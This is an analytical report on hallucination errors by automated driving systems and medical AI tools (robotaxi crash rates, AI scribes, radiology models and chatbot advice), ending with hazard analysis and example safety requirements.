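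Cummings's figure for human drivers also has a problem. She cites *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates Using Naturalistic Data* (Goodall, 2021), where the closest number is 32.3 per cent, the share of all US crashes that are rear-end collisions. Each of these crashes involves a car in front and a car behind, so the share of drivers' crashes in which they are hit from behind must be lower. Goodall's other figures imply about 18 per cent (3.6 of 20.2 crashes per million miles, in a study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving). If that is the right comparison, the gap is wider than Cummings thought, which strengthens her argument.

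Rates per mile avoid the trouble with shares, and Goodall calculated them for automated vehicles tested in California up to March 2020.

| Vehicles | Times hit from behind per million miles | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Automated, all developers | 17.2 | 14.2–20.7 |
| Cruise, mostly central San Francisco | 43.6 | 33.5–56.0 |
| Waymo, mostly suburban Mountain View | 10.4 | 7.5–14.0 |
| Human-driven, all roads | 3.6 | 3.0–4.3 |
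| Human-driven, business and industrial areas | 7.6 | 6.1–9.4 |
| Human-driven, dense urban areas | 6.6 | 2.0–16.0 |

Other drivers rear-ended the automated cars nearly five times as often as they rear-ended human-driven ones. Much of the difference disappears when the comparison is with similar streets. Waymo's uncertainty interval overlaps the one for human drivers in business areas, but Cruise's is far above both human figures. Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, had argued in 2017 that its cars encountered 39 times more interactions in San Francisco than in suburban Phoenix. Goodall couldn't rule out that this explained the excess, because there was no good data on minor crashes in very dense cities.

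Goodall then separated cars that were moving when hit from cars that had stopped. For moving cars, the automated rate of 8.4 per million miles was not significantly different from the human rate of 6.5 in business areas. For stopped cars, the rates were 8.9 for automated cars and 1.8 for human-driven cars. He concluded that if the cars' behaviour contributed, where and when they stopped was a more likely cause than how sharply they braked. A car that stops completely before turning right on a red light can surprise a driver who expected it to roll through, even without a false detection.

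That argument weakens the phantom-braking explanation but doesn't rule it out. A car that brakes for a phantom may be at a standstill by the time it is hit, as in the 30-miles-an-hour example, and would then count as stopped. Cruise cars were also moving in 70 per cent of the crashes in which another vehicle hit them from behind, compared with 21 per cent for Waymo.

Later counts disagree on the size of the problem. *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025) covers 322 crashes, of which 105 were rear-end collisions with a stopped lead vehicle and only 35 with one that was slowing down. That fits Goodall's account better than Cummings's. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) examines 145 San Francisco crashes of cars with safety drivers between December 2019 and November 2022. The automated car was rear-ended in 29 per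 cent of them, compared with Goodall's 73 per cent. Because this share varies so much with the period, city and coding, it is a weak basis for a diagnosis.

The preprint by Nascimento and colleagues reverses Cummings's order. It describes missed detections as the most frequent failure across the major operators, with phantom detections common mainly in Tesla's camera-based system. However, it relies on reported incidents and recalls rather than a count of all crashes, and news outlets have more reason to cover a robotaxi that hits a pole than one that gets a dented bumper.

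The rates support Cummings's observation that other vehicles hit self-driving cars from behind unusually often, at least up to 2020, but not the further conclusion that hallucinations cause half of all crashes.

### What would settle the cause

A car can also stop suddenly and needlessly because of a prediction or planning error, rather than a false detection. In June 2022 a Cruise robotaxi stopped halfway through a left turn because its software expected an oncoming Prius to turn, which wasn't physically possible at the Prius's speed. The Prius hit it, and people in both cars were injured. According to Cummings in IEEE Spectrum, the software had correctly detected the Prius but mispredicted what it would do. The test car that kept stopping beside a traffic cone seems to have had a planner fault.

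Public records rarely separate these causes. Companies must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, and *Data-Driven Analysis of Crash Patterns in SAE Level 2 and Level 4 Automated Vehicles* (2025) found 137 data fields in those reports. The fields include the other vehicle's movement before the crash and the damaged area of each car. But damage to a rear bumper doesn't show whether the car braked for an object that wasn't there, a child or a red light. It also isn't always clear whether the automated system or the driver braked. In 18 per cent of the San Francisco crashes from 2019 to 2022, the system had been switched off right before the impact.

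A crash narrative would help if it named the object the car was braking for. In most cases, the vehicle's logs could show whether a false detection caused the braking. An investigator would need the object list at the moment of the braking command, the planner's reason for the command, and the raw camera, radar and lidar recordings. If the list contains an object that isn't in the recordings, the detection was false. Replaying the drive with that object deleted would then show whether the car would still have braked. To calculate a rate, operators would also have to count the times cars braked hard for nonexistent objects without crashing, and record the miles driven.

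Companies have little incentive to release any of this. Cummings contrasts their secrecy with commercial aviation in the 1990s, where airlines shared accident reports as they introduced more automation. She writes that experts at first blamed phantom-braking crashes on drivers who followed too closely. Phantom braking and close following can both contribute to the same crash, since it takes a sudden stop and a short gap.

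The evidence about phantom braking in privately owned cars comes mostly from complaints. NHTSA wrote to Tesla in May 2022 about 758 of them, covering the Model 3 and Model Y. Cummings reported in February 2026 that the agency had opened an investigation and that class actions against Tesla were pending in the United States and Australia, but gave no outcome for the investigation. The complaints show that many drivers saw no reason for the braking, but they can't be converted into a rate for robotaxis, which have different sensors and software.

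### The Cruise crash of October 2023

The best-known robotaxi crash happened at night in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 and did not involve a phantom object. The following account comes mostly from Cummings.

1. A car with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi's software had predicted a collision at least seven seconds earlier, but the robotaxi neither slowed nor sounded its horn, and it sped up as it approached.
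2. The robotaxi detected the woman and braked hard, but it hit her and she fell underneath.
3. The software lost her. The car had no sensors that could detect a person beneath it.
4. The software classified the impact as a collision from the side, as Cruise later told the regulator. The programmed response to such a collision was to pull out of traffic.
5. The robotaxi drove towards the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet. She spent almost a year in hospital.

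The car failed to slow down because the planner didn't use a correct prediction, which was a planning failure. Losing track of the woman under the car was a missed detection. Only the side-collision label was a hallucination, meaning a false output that the software treated as fact. It contradicted what the camera had detected a moment before, and the car responded by pulling over, which would have been correct if the side collision had happened.

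Cummings classifies the case under unexpected actions by others, which describes only the first step. Her table gives each crash one category, so it can't represent a chain like this, and her 10 per cent for missed detections may be too low. Her explanation for the dragging, that computer-vision AI has no memory, is too sweeping, because trackers are designed to keep a record of objects that have gone out of view. Cruise's software failed to do this for the pedestrian. A rule that the car must stay still after any contact with a pedestrian would have prevented the dragging even with both perception errors.

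### When a language model explains or plans the driving

Some developers are adding vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text, to automated driving systems. The consequences of a hallucination depend on what the model's output is used for.

If the model only explains the driving, a false explanation doesn't affect how the car drives. The software might brake for a shadow while the model tells the passenger that a cyclist pulled out. The harm comes later, when the explanation leads a safety driver to relax or an investigator to look for the fault in the wrong place. An explanation is good evidence of why a car braked only if the planner used it to decide, as the traffic-cone car's planner used its labels. An explanation written alongside the decision may be plausible but wrong.

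If a language model helps plan the driving, a pedestrian it invents has the same effect as a false detection by a conventional system. But the model can invent one without a shadow or insect to trigger it. Asadi and colleagues tested models that described missing pictures. Those models weren't driving cars, but a driving model with a dead camera would be in a similar position. Engineers can program a car to stop when a camera feed fails, but they shouldn't rely on the model's answer to reveal the failure.

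A developer can check whether a model uses the image of a road scene by asking it the same question three times: with the right image, with no image and with an image of a different road. If the answer stays the same, the model wasn't using the image. An ordinary accuracy score can miss this problem, because "slow down for the crossing" is often correct whatever the image shows.

Cummings argues that generative AI can't reason reliably about space or verify its own work, and so shouldn't be used in safety-critical systems such as weapons. Her figures on spatial reasoning are weak support for a judgement about driving today, because they come from tests of GPT-4, a 2023 model, and from a study of models that generate images from text.

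Delay is a separate problem, because a language model writes its answer token by token. In the simulated junction, information that arrived 0.58 seconds late tripled the odds of a collision. Leaving emergency braking to a faster conventional system avoids that delay, but the faster system can still mistake a shadow for an obstacle and brake.

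## How false outputs reach clinical decisions

A false output usually affects treatment only if a person fails to catch it. That person may be a doctor signing an AI-drafted note or asking a model about a case, someone reading a model's description of a scan, or a patient using a chatbot at home. Their chance of catching the error depends largely on what they can check it against.

### Words that nobody spoke

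An AI scribe drafts the clinical note from the audio of a consultation. A speech recogniser transcribes the audio, a language model condenses the transcript into a note, and the clinician edits and signs it. Both models can add things that nobody said.

The best-known evidence about speech recognisers concerns OpenAI's Whisper. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 13,140 short recordings in April and May 2023. The recordings came from research interviews, not clinic visits. People with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, retold fairy tales or described pictures. In 187 recordings, or 1.4 per cent, Whisper invented phrases or whole sentences. When one speaker said that a firefighter or some other rescuer might be coming, Whisper added a worker who had "sustained critical shock". The researchers classed 38 per cent of the transcripts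 with invented text as harmful, because they contained violence, made-up people or illnesses, or false signs of authority such as website links.

Koenecke and colleagues identified invented text by comparing two runs of the same recording, since invented text tended to change between runs while correctly transcribed speech did not. This method misses anything Whisper invented identically both times, so 1.4 per cent is probably too low for that version. Whisper improved quickly, and when the team reran the 187 recordings in December 2023, only 12 still produced hallucinations.

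Pauses in speech seem to be part of the reason Whisper invents text. It did so in 1.7 per cent of recordings of people with aphasia and 1.2 per cent of the others. The recordings of people with aphasia had no speech for 41 per cent of their length, compared with 15 per cent for the others. An AI scribe with the same weakness would make more errors for patients who speak slowly after a stroke, and those patients may also find it harder to correct the record.

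The weakness is clearest in recordings with no speech. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a later version, Whisper large-v3, wrote text for 86.88 per cent of the non-speech recordings tested. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier test of the same version in which the rate was 40.3 per cent. The gap suggests the rate depends heavily on which sounds the testers choose. Neither figure estimates the error rate in a consultation, where people are talking most of the time.

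Koenecke and colleagues ran the 187 recordings through services from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and two smaller companies, found no comparable hallucinations, and concluded that the problem was then specific to OpenAI. But they had picked those recordings because Whisper failed on them, which gave its competitors an advantage. Newer results suggest that other models have the problem too. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), which is about whispered speech rather than OpenAI's Whisper, four other speech models produced text for between 25 and 36 per cent of recordings that contained only noise.

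The standard accuracy measure for speech recognition does little to expose these errors. Word error rate is

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S, D and I are the numbers of words the system substituted, deleted and inserted, and N is the number of words actually spoken. If a recogniser adds a five-word sentence about a drug to a consultation of 1,500 words, the error rate rises by a third of a percentage point, the same as for five misspelled fillers. For a silent recording N is zero, so the measure is undefined.

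To reduce invented text, developers can remove silent stretches before transcription or change the recogniser itself. Aparin and colleagues adjusted Whisper's internal activations, which cut the rate of invented text for large-v3 from 86.88 to 27.33 per cent with a small loss of accuracy on real speech. Only someone who remembers the conversation or replays the audio can catch the invented words that remain.

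### What the draft note adds and leaves out

The language model can introduce errors into the clinical note even when the transcript is perfect. In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) studied how GPT-4 writes notes from existing transcripts of mock primary care consultations. They ran 18 experiments with 25 transcripts each, mostly varying the model's instructions. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, sentence by sentence, and a senior clinician settled disagreements. An error counted as "major" if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

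| | Invented content | Omitted content |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences affected | 191 of 12,999 in the notes (1.47%) | 1,712 of 49,590 in the transcripts (3.45%) |
| Major errors | 84 (44% of inventions) | 286 (16.7% of omissions) |
| Major errors per 100 notes | 19 | 64 |

Asgari and colleagues emphasise that an invention was more likely than an omission to be a major error. But omissions were so much more common that they produced over three times as many major errors as inventions did. Omissions are also harder for a clinician to notice, because nothing on the page shows that an allergy, for example, has been left out.

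Rates per sentence make the problem look smaller than it is. A rate of 1.47 per cent works out at about 42 invented sentences per 100 notes. Nearly a third of the inventions were negations, which contradicted something that had been said. These mostly appeared in the plan, the part of the note that sets out next steps for colleagues and the patient. A colleague who wasn't in the room can't tell whether the note is right.

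The average also doesn't describe any actual product. One experiment, which told the model to extract a list of facts before writing the note, produced 54 of the 191 inventions. The best set-ups did much better. One had two major inventions and no major omissions in 25 notes, but with so few notes, the true share with a major omission could still be as high as about 14 per cent. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, which develops such software, and the model they tested, GPT-4, is now old.

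At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024 and assessed 356 of them for errors, according to *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, published in 2026. *Ambient AI in Medicine*, an article by the medical-records software company Praxis EMR, reports hallucinations in 11.5 per cent of the assessed notes and accidental omissions in 18 per cent. If the assessed notes were typical, about 870 of the 7,545 drafts contained a hallucination. The assessed notes may not have been typical, since they made up fewer than one in 20 of the total.

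In a test by the US Veterans Health Administration, 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from the same recordings of standardised visits, and the scribes' notes were consistently worse, RT Magazine reports. TechTarget, describing what appears to be the same study, adds that raters didn't know who had written each note, and that the scribes handled background noise, face masks and non-native English speakers less consistently than clinicians did. This seems to conflict with Asgari and colleagues, who found that clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than GPT-4's, though fewer omissions. But GPT-4 was working from clean transcripts, and the veterans' study scored notes on organisation and usefulness as well as accuracy. A hospital with noisy consulting rooms will probably get results closer to the veterans' study.

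Some errors are easy to spot. *Transforming Cardiology with AI* describes a Dutch-language scribe in a cardiology clinic that turned the stomach drug pantoprazole into "plantenzorg" (plant care). The same clinic caught a more dangerous error, "Advice: continue chemotherapy", in the draft for a patient who had only described past cancer treatment. The cardiologist noticed it because the advice was outside cardiology, but it would have looked normal in an oncologist's note.

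A wrong dose or a missing allergy can look normal in a clinical note. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* used simulated medication histories to test a scribe that processed video as well as audio. The scribe recorded 46 of 2,160 items wrongly, or 2 per cent. It changed one strength from 145 mg to 160 mg and recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies. Reading the note carefully won't reveal either mistake. Software could compare the doses with the pharmacy's records, and a nurse could read the allergies back to the patient. The pharmacy check would miss an error in a drug prescribed for the first time that day.

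*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined 200 encounters and found that clinicians edited clinical facts much more often than style. They edited orders for tests and procedures most often, followed by symptoms, prescriptions and diagnoses. Many of these edits corrected factual discrepancies, but others added detail or reorganised the text, so the number of edits is not a count of errors. It also excludes any errors the clinicians missed.

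### False statements already in the record

Once a clinician signs a note, other people and software treat it as fact. Klang (2026) argues that evaluations of AI scribes should follow errors beyond the draft, because staff and AI tools copy, summarise and code signed notes, and small errors can compound. Suppose a scribe invents a diagnosis of kidney disease, nobody removes it, and a second model repeats it in a summary of the record. A third model may then recommend a lower drug dose because of it. The next doctor finds the diagnosis in two documents and may take the repetition as confirmation.

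In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, including Klang, tested how models respond to false material of this kind. They gave six models, including GPT-4o, 300 short case descriptions that physicians had checked. Each contained one invented detail, such as a laboratory test, a physical sign or a disease that doesn't exist. The researchers counted a hallucination whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail.

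Omar and colleagues report hallucination rates of 50 to 82 per cent across the models. A prompt designed to reduce hallucinations lowered the average from 66 to 44 per cent. For GPT-4o, the best model, it lowered the rate from 53 to 23 per cent, so the 50 to 82 per cent range evidently excludes the best results with that prompt. Setting the models to choose their most probable words, which makes answers less random, had no significant effect. This makes sense if the most probable continuation of a case that mentions a disease is text about that disease.

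The warning therefore helped a lot, but GPT-4o still elaborated on nearly one in four invented details. Omar and colleagues conclude that prompts reduce these errors without eliminating them. Because every case contained an invented detail, the experiment can't show how often a warned model would reject a real but rare disease. A hospital would need to know that too, since missing such a disease is also dangerous.

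The rates measure what happens once a record contains a false detail. They don't estimate how often models mislead doctors in practice, because few records contain a non-existent disease. A realistic false detail, such as a wrong drug allergy, doesn't contradict medical knowledge, so it may be harder for a model to catch than an invented disease.

In February 2026 the same group published a larger study, *Mapping the susceptibility of large language models to medical misinformation across clinical notes and social media*, in *The Lancet Digital Health*. The team took real hospital discharge notes, inserted one false recommendation into each, and gave them to 20 models. One note advised a patient with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. The models accepted the false recommendations in about 47 per cent of cases, and accepted health myths from Reddit in about 9 per cent.

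The style of the hospital notes may partly explain why models accepted the false claims in them more often, but the two sets of claims also differed in content. Training data contains many rebuttals of popular myths, but none of a recommendation that the researchers made up. To separate the two explanations, a test would have to present the same false claim in both styles.

Someone who knows the patient or the treatment well enough to question the premise is best placed to stop this kind of error. A doctor asking about an unfamiliar result from another hospital is less able to do so, because the record and the model's answer both support the result. Checking the detail in a trusted source can help. *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare* (Heydari and Alavi, 2026) describes a urology system that searched reference documents before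 answering. When asked about an invented disease, "Aadhises", it identified the disease as fabricated and declined to answer. This is a single example, and reference documents can't show whether a patient has a real disease named in the question.

### Findings that are not in the image

A model that reads medical images can invent a finding even when the image and the record are both correct. In *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 180 images from a German hospital, split equally between X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. Two radiologists had chosen the single image that best showed each patient's problem. Each model assessed every image twice, once without any information about the patient and once with the patient's age, sex and main complaint, for a total of 2,520 assessments.

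In 1,875 assessments (74.4 per cent), the models reported at least one finding that wasn't in the image. They gave the right diagnosis in only 17.3 per cent of assessments.

| | Without patient information | With patient information |
|---|---|---|
| Invented a finding | 1,026 of 1,260 (81.4%) | 849 of 1,260 (67.4%) |
| Correct diagnosis | 134 of 1,260 (10.6%) | 302 of 1,260 (24.0%) |

(The paper also gives the overall hallucination rate without patient information as 83.5 per cent, but prints it beside the same count of 1,026, which makes 81.4 per cent.)

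The improvement doesn't show that the models saw more in the images when they had patient information. They often said that symptoms or age had guided the diagnosis, without mentioning any specific feature of the image. A model that guesses appendicitis from the complaint can then list the usual signs of appendicitis, and some of those will really be there if the guess is right. The information also turned some correct diagnoses into wrong ones. A scan is most valuable when it contradicts what the doctor expects, and a model that relies on the complaint is likely to fail in exactly those cases. (Models can even describe images they never received.)

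The researchers also asked the models which finding had led to the diagnosis, but only in the reading with patient information. That question gave the models an extra opportunity to invent something, so the 14-point fall may understate the effect of the information.

Invented findings were also hard to recognise from the text. Von der Stück and colleagues asked radiologists whether each finding a model described would fit the model's diagnosis, regardless of whether the finding was present. Overall, 70.2 per cent of the findings fitted. The figure was 95.6 per cent for Gemini 2.0, the most accurate model, although it invented findings in 51.7 per cent of its assessments. A radiologist can compare the description with the image, but a general practitioner or a patient who uploads a scan may be able to judge only whether the description makes sense.

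The team ran its tests between December 2024 and March 2025 on models that are now old: OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, two Google systems (Gemini 2.0 and Vision AI), Perplexity AI, and two models run on local computers, LLaVA-1.6 and the biomedical LLaVA-Med-v1.5. Later models have done far better in examinations. Von der Stück and colleagues note that on a radiology board examination with many images, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview scored 76.0 per cent and OpenAI's o3 scored 75.0, both above the human average of 72.9.

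Examination scores are a poor measure of how often a model invents findings. ChatGPT-4o scored 59 per cent on one set of board questions but 19.9 per cent in another study that gave it only images, so the format can change the score greatly. An examination also gives full credit for a correct answer even if the model justifies it with a shadow that isn't in the image. The 74.4 per cent figure should not be applied to current models, but the examination scores don't show that those models have stopped inventing findings.

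For now, the best protection is to have a trained reader interpret the image before seeing the model's description. This loses some of the time savings that a hospital would buy the model for. It also doesn't protect a patient at home who asks a chatbot about a scan.

### A patient acting alone

When a patient asks a chatbot for advice and follows it, no clinician sees the answer. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes the best-documented injury of this kind. A 60-year-old man wanted to remove chloride from his diet after reading about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride). After consulting a chatbot, he spent three months using sodium bromide, bought online, in place of salt. He came to hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and later developed hallucinations. His blood contained 1,700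 mg of bromide per litre, more than 200 times the upper end of the normal range. He recovered after about three weeks in hospital.

The man said he had made the change after consulting ChatGPT. His doctors never obtained the conversation, so nobody knows how he worded the question, which version he used, or whether the answer included a warning that he ignored. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 themselves what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

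The man was certainly poisoned, but the chatbot's part in it is only partly known. Its answer may not have been a hallucination. Bromide can replace chloride in some chemical uses, such as cleaning, so the answer may have been true but disastrous as dietary advice. A factual test could have marked it correct. The man needed to be asked what he wanted the substitute for, as a pharmacist would probably have done.

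A single case also doesn't show how often this happens. In most tests of ordinary questions from patients and families, severe errors are uncommon. The gastroenterologists who judged the pancreatitis answers rated none of them above low risk. Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer’s disease*, describe a study in which clinicians checked ChatGPT-3.5's answers to 60 posts by people caring for someone with dementia and found none that were fabricated or harmful. With only 60 answers, the true rate of such errors could still be as high as about 6 per cent, and test questions rarely include a plan as unusual as replacing salt with bromide.

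### From error rates to injured patients

The bromide report documents an injury but doesn't show how often such injuries occur. The studies of notes and images measure error rates, though mostly without following the errors through to treatment. Asgari and colleagues and the physicians in the Davis pilot graded errors by the harm they could do if nobody corrected them. Those grades are useful for deciding which errors to fix, but they are predictions of harm rather than observations of it.

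For a scribe, the expected number of patients harmed per 1,000 notes is roughly

1,000 × e × m × a × h

where e is the average number of serious errors in a draft, m is the share that the clinician misses, a is the share of missed errors that someone acts on, and h is the share of those actions that injure the patient. In the GPT-4 experiments, e for invented content was 84 in 450, or about 0.19. If clinicians missed one serious error in ten, about 19 would remain in every 1,000 signed notes. That one in ten is only an illustration, and the experiments provide no values for a and h. Two hospitals with the same scribe could have very different numbers of injuries.

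Few researchers have tried to fill the gap. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites a review of 30 such studies, only one of which analysed risks to patient safety. The checklist also cites hallucination rates ranging from 1.47 to 61.6 per cent, so even the first term in the formula is uncertain. Adiniaev and colleagues reviewed 11 studies of Alzheimer's disease and mild cognitive impairment, of which two counted hallucinations and none followed a model's use in clinical care.

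Reports from users give evidence closer to clinical practice. Murray, Yazdany and Chen (2025) analysed feedback from clinicians using an AI scribe in a large US hospital system and found that transcription errors could create safety risks, especially in medication and treatment. Such feedback helps identify problems, but it can't be used to calculate an error rate, because clinicians who notice no problem have little reason to submit it and errors nobody noticed are missing. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, clinicians audited their own notes and found hallucinations to be infrequent, but they too may have missed errors.

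A study of actual harm would have to compare signed notes, rather than drafts, with recordings of the visits, then follow the errors into prescriptions, tests and later admissions. It would also need a comparison group of clinicians writing notes without AI. Earlier research cited by Asgari and colleagues found an average of one error and four omissions per human-written note, so some patients would be harmed by mistakes in their records even if no hospital used an AI scribe.

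## Stating the requirement and ranking errors by harm

A requirement that a system be "accurate" is too vague to test. A testable requirement must specify which decision the system informs, who uses it and under what operating conditions. It must also include the unacceptable outcomes, a baseline for comparison, and a tolerated error rate for each severity tier.

### Choosing the comparison

A developer can compare a system with current practice, with a competent human or with a fixed limit. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes the usual principle for cars, that the automated function should be no riskier than a competent human driver or the system it replaces. A fixed limit, such as one dangerous answer in 10,000, is easier to check because it needs no comparison group, but it may be much stricter or laxer than current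 practice.

How a model compares with humans depends on which errors the tester counts. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, physicians' ward-round records for poisoned patients averaged 1.38 errors each, compared with 2.31 for GPT-5.1 and 2.56 for a DeepSeek model. The physicians averaged 0.28 fabrications per record, and the models 0.24 and 0.26 respectively. Both models would therefore meet a requirement to fabricate no more than a physician, but would fail a requirement to make no more errors overall, mainly because they left more out.

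A small comparison can also make a system look equivalent to experts without establishing that it is. A reviewer in *Comparative Evaluation of a Medical Large Language Model* judged 8 of 50 answers from a model harmful, and 19 of 150 from clinical experts. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only 50 answers, the model's true rate could be from about 7 to 29 per cent.

### Hazard analysis

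Developers find the unacceptable outcomes through hazard analysis, which means working out in advance how a system could hurt someone. Cars and medical devices have separate standards for hazard analysis, but the main steps are similar.

1. Describe the intended use, including the misuse that people will predictably try.
2. List the dangerous things the system could do, such as braking for nothing or recommending a drug to which the patient is allergic.
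3. Trace how each one could lead to injury. A car behind may be following too closely, or a nurse may give the drug without checking the record.
4. Estimate how severe the injury could be and how likely it is.
5. Compare the risk with a limit chosen beforehand.
6. Reduce any risk above the limit, then estimate it again.
7. Test the system, and keep collecting reports of problems after release.

The car standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) deals with danger from a system in which nothing has broken. In one of its examples, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes. The circumstances that cause the mistake are the "triggering condition", and the software's poor recognition is a "performance insufficiency". A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed component.

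ISO 21448 lets developers set aside a dangerous behaviour only if each hazard it creates is harmless or generally controllable (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025, *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*). Needless braking fails that test because the driver behind can't always avoid a collision. When a behaviour fails, developers search for the conditions that trigger it and, as *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) explains, turn them into test scenarios with pass and fail criteria. They must also show that the risk from scenarios nobody has thought of is acceptable, so the standard recommends long-term fleet testing as well.

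ISO 14971 is the equivalent for medical devices. An employee of the manufacturer Philips, van Vroonhoven (2022), in *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971*, explains that developers can split the probability of harm into two parts:

P = P₁ × P₂

P₁ is the probability that a hazardous situation arises, and P₂ is the probability that it leads to harm. For an AI scribe, P₁ is the probability that the scribe makes an error, nobody corrects it, and someone acts on it. P₂ is the probability that the action injures the patient. Developers have to consider mild harms as well as the worst case, because a mild harm that happens often can be the greater risk.

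ISO 14971 also ranks the ways of reducing a risk. Manufacturers should first try to design the danger out, then add protective measures, and rely on warnings or instructions only if those are not enough. For example, they could limit a medication tool to drugs the hospital stocks, then add separate software to block any recommendation that conflicts with a recorded allergy. A notice telling users to check every answer would come last. If the remaining risk is still too high and the benefits don't outweigh it, the manufacturer must change the device, restrict its use or abandon it.

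Both standards leave the developer to set and justify the limit. ISO 21448 defines an unreasonable risk as one that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", but this definition doesn't set a numerical limit.

### Two example requirements

For needless emergency braking, an annex to ISO 21448 contains an example of how to derive the number. Betschinske and colleagues explain that the braking must be no more likely than a rear-end collision caused by humans. The average distance between such collisions is

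B = M / A

where M is the total distance that all vehicles drive in a year and A is the number of rear-end collisions. Goodall's rate for human-driven cars, 3.6 per million miles, makes B about 280,000 miles. A safety factor of 2 raises the required distance to about 560,000 miles. The comparison is strict in one respect, since most needless braking doesn't cause a collision. It is lenient in another, because it credits the system with preventing every rear-end collision, which no such system can do.

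A requirement for the braking system could then read as follows. Apart from the 560,000 miles, the numbers are only illustrations.

> On public roads at 20 to 70 miles an hour, with a licensed driver supervising, the system may brake hard for a nonexistent object at most once in 560,000 miles. It may brake needlessly at most once in 1,000 miles if the braking is too gentle to make a following driver react. At 30 miles an hour, the car must stop short of an adult who steps out 30 metres ahead in at least 99 of 100 test runs. Each limit applies separately by day, at night and in rain.

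Without the sentence about the pedestrian, a system that never braked would pass.

The next requirement is for a tool that advises on medication, again with illustrative numbers.

> The tool advises ward doctors and pharmacists whether a drug and dose suit an adult inpatient whose allergies, weight, kidney function and current drugs are on record. At most 1 answer in 10,000 may contain advice that could kill or permanently injure the patient, at most 1 in 1,000 may contain advice that could cause temporary harm, and at most 1 in 50 may contain any other error. A missing warning counts as an error. The error rates for the two harmful categories must also be no higher than those of hospital pharmacists answering the same questions. All limits apply separately to patients over 75 and to patients with kidney disease. The tool must decline questions about children and report any drug name it can't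 identify.

A developer could meet the error limits by making the tool decline almost every question, so a full version of the requirement would also set a minimum share of questions it must answer.

### An audit that separated errors by harm

In *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, Allaf and Ozcan (2026) measured how much difference severity tiers make. They gave five language models the same 100 questions about orthodontics, without web access. Forty-five of the questions contained something invented, such as a bracket system that doesn't exist.

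They then sorted the errors by what a clinician might do because of them. An invented treatment protocol was "clinical" because it could change the patient's treatment. An invented appliance was "operational" because it could waste time or money. A citation that nobody could trace was "epistemic" because it made the answer harder to check.

Of the 500 responses, 449 (89.8 per cent) contained a hallucination, but only 65 (13.0 per cent) fell into the clinical tier.

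| Model | Any hallucination | Clinical tier |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 16% |

Citations account for much of the higher figure. Llama 3.3 averaged 10.8 citations per response, nearly half of them untraceable, while Claude Opus 4.5 averaged three, with 16 per cent untraceable. The total also includes 78 responses that counted as hallucinations only because the checking software failed to get a result from a database. Without them, the overall rate is 74.2 per cent.

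Allaf and Ozcan conclude that the two measures rank the models differently, but the only difference is that DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o swap places. The gap between the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, and the worst, Llama 3.3, shrinks from 27 percentage points for all hallucinations to 6 for the clinical tier, while the ratio of their rates grows from 1.4 to 1.6. No two models differed significantly in the clinical tier after correction for multiple comparisons. The audit is therefore much better evidence that most hallucinations were not of the most serious kind than it is about which model is safest.

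Even the 13 per cent depends on the tiers, which the researchers chose themselves after the main analysis. No outside clinician rated the responses. Under six alternative definitions, the clinical share ranged from 11.4 to 43.6 per cent. Counting invented appliances as clinical, which is reasonable if an orthodontist might plan treatment around one, raised it to 24.8 per cent.

Clinical-tier errors appeared in 26.7 per cent of responses to questions whose premise included something invented and 1.8 per cent of responses to other questions. But the coding rules could record an invented protocol only when the question included something invented. For other questions, they covered only certain wrong numbers and four outdated claims, so 1.8 per cent is probably too low. They also had no category for omissions. The models were not the latest available (the version of GPT-4o dated from November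 2024), so neither percentage is a good estimate for a current system in ordinary use.

### When the average favours the more harmful system

Suppose a hospital is choosing between two systems, each of which would make 10,000 decisions a year.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 2,000 (20%) | 500 (5%) |
| Harmful errors | 50 (0.5%) | 200 (2%) |
| Other errors | 1,950 | 300 |

A hospital that compared accuracy would choose System B, at 95 per cent against 80, and would get 150 more harmful errors a year.

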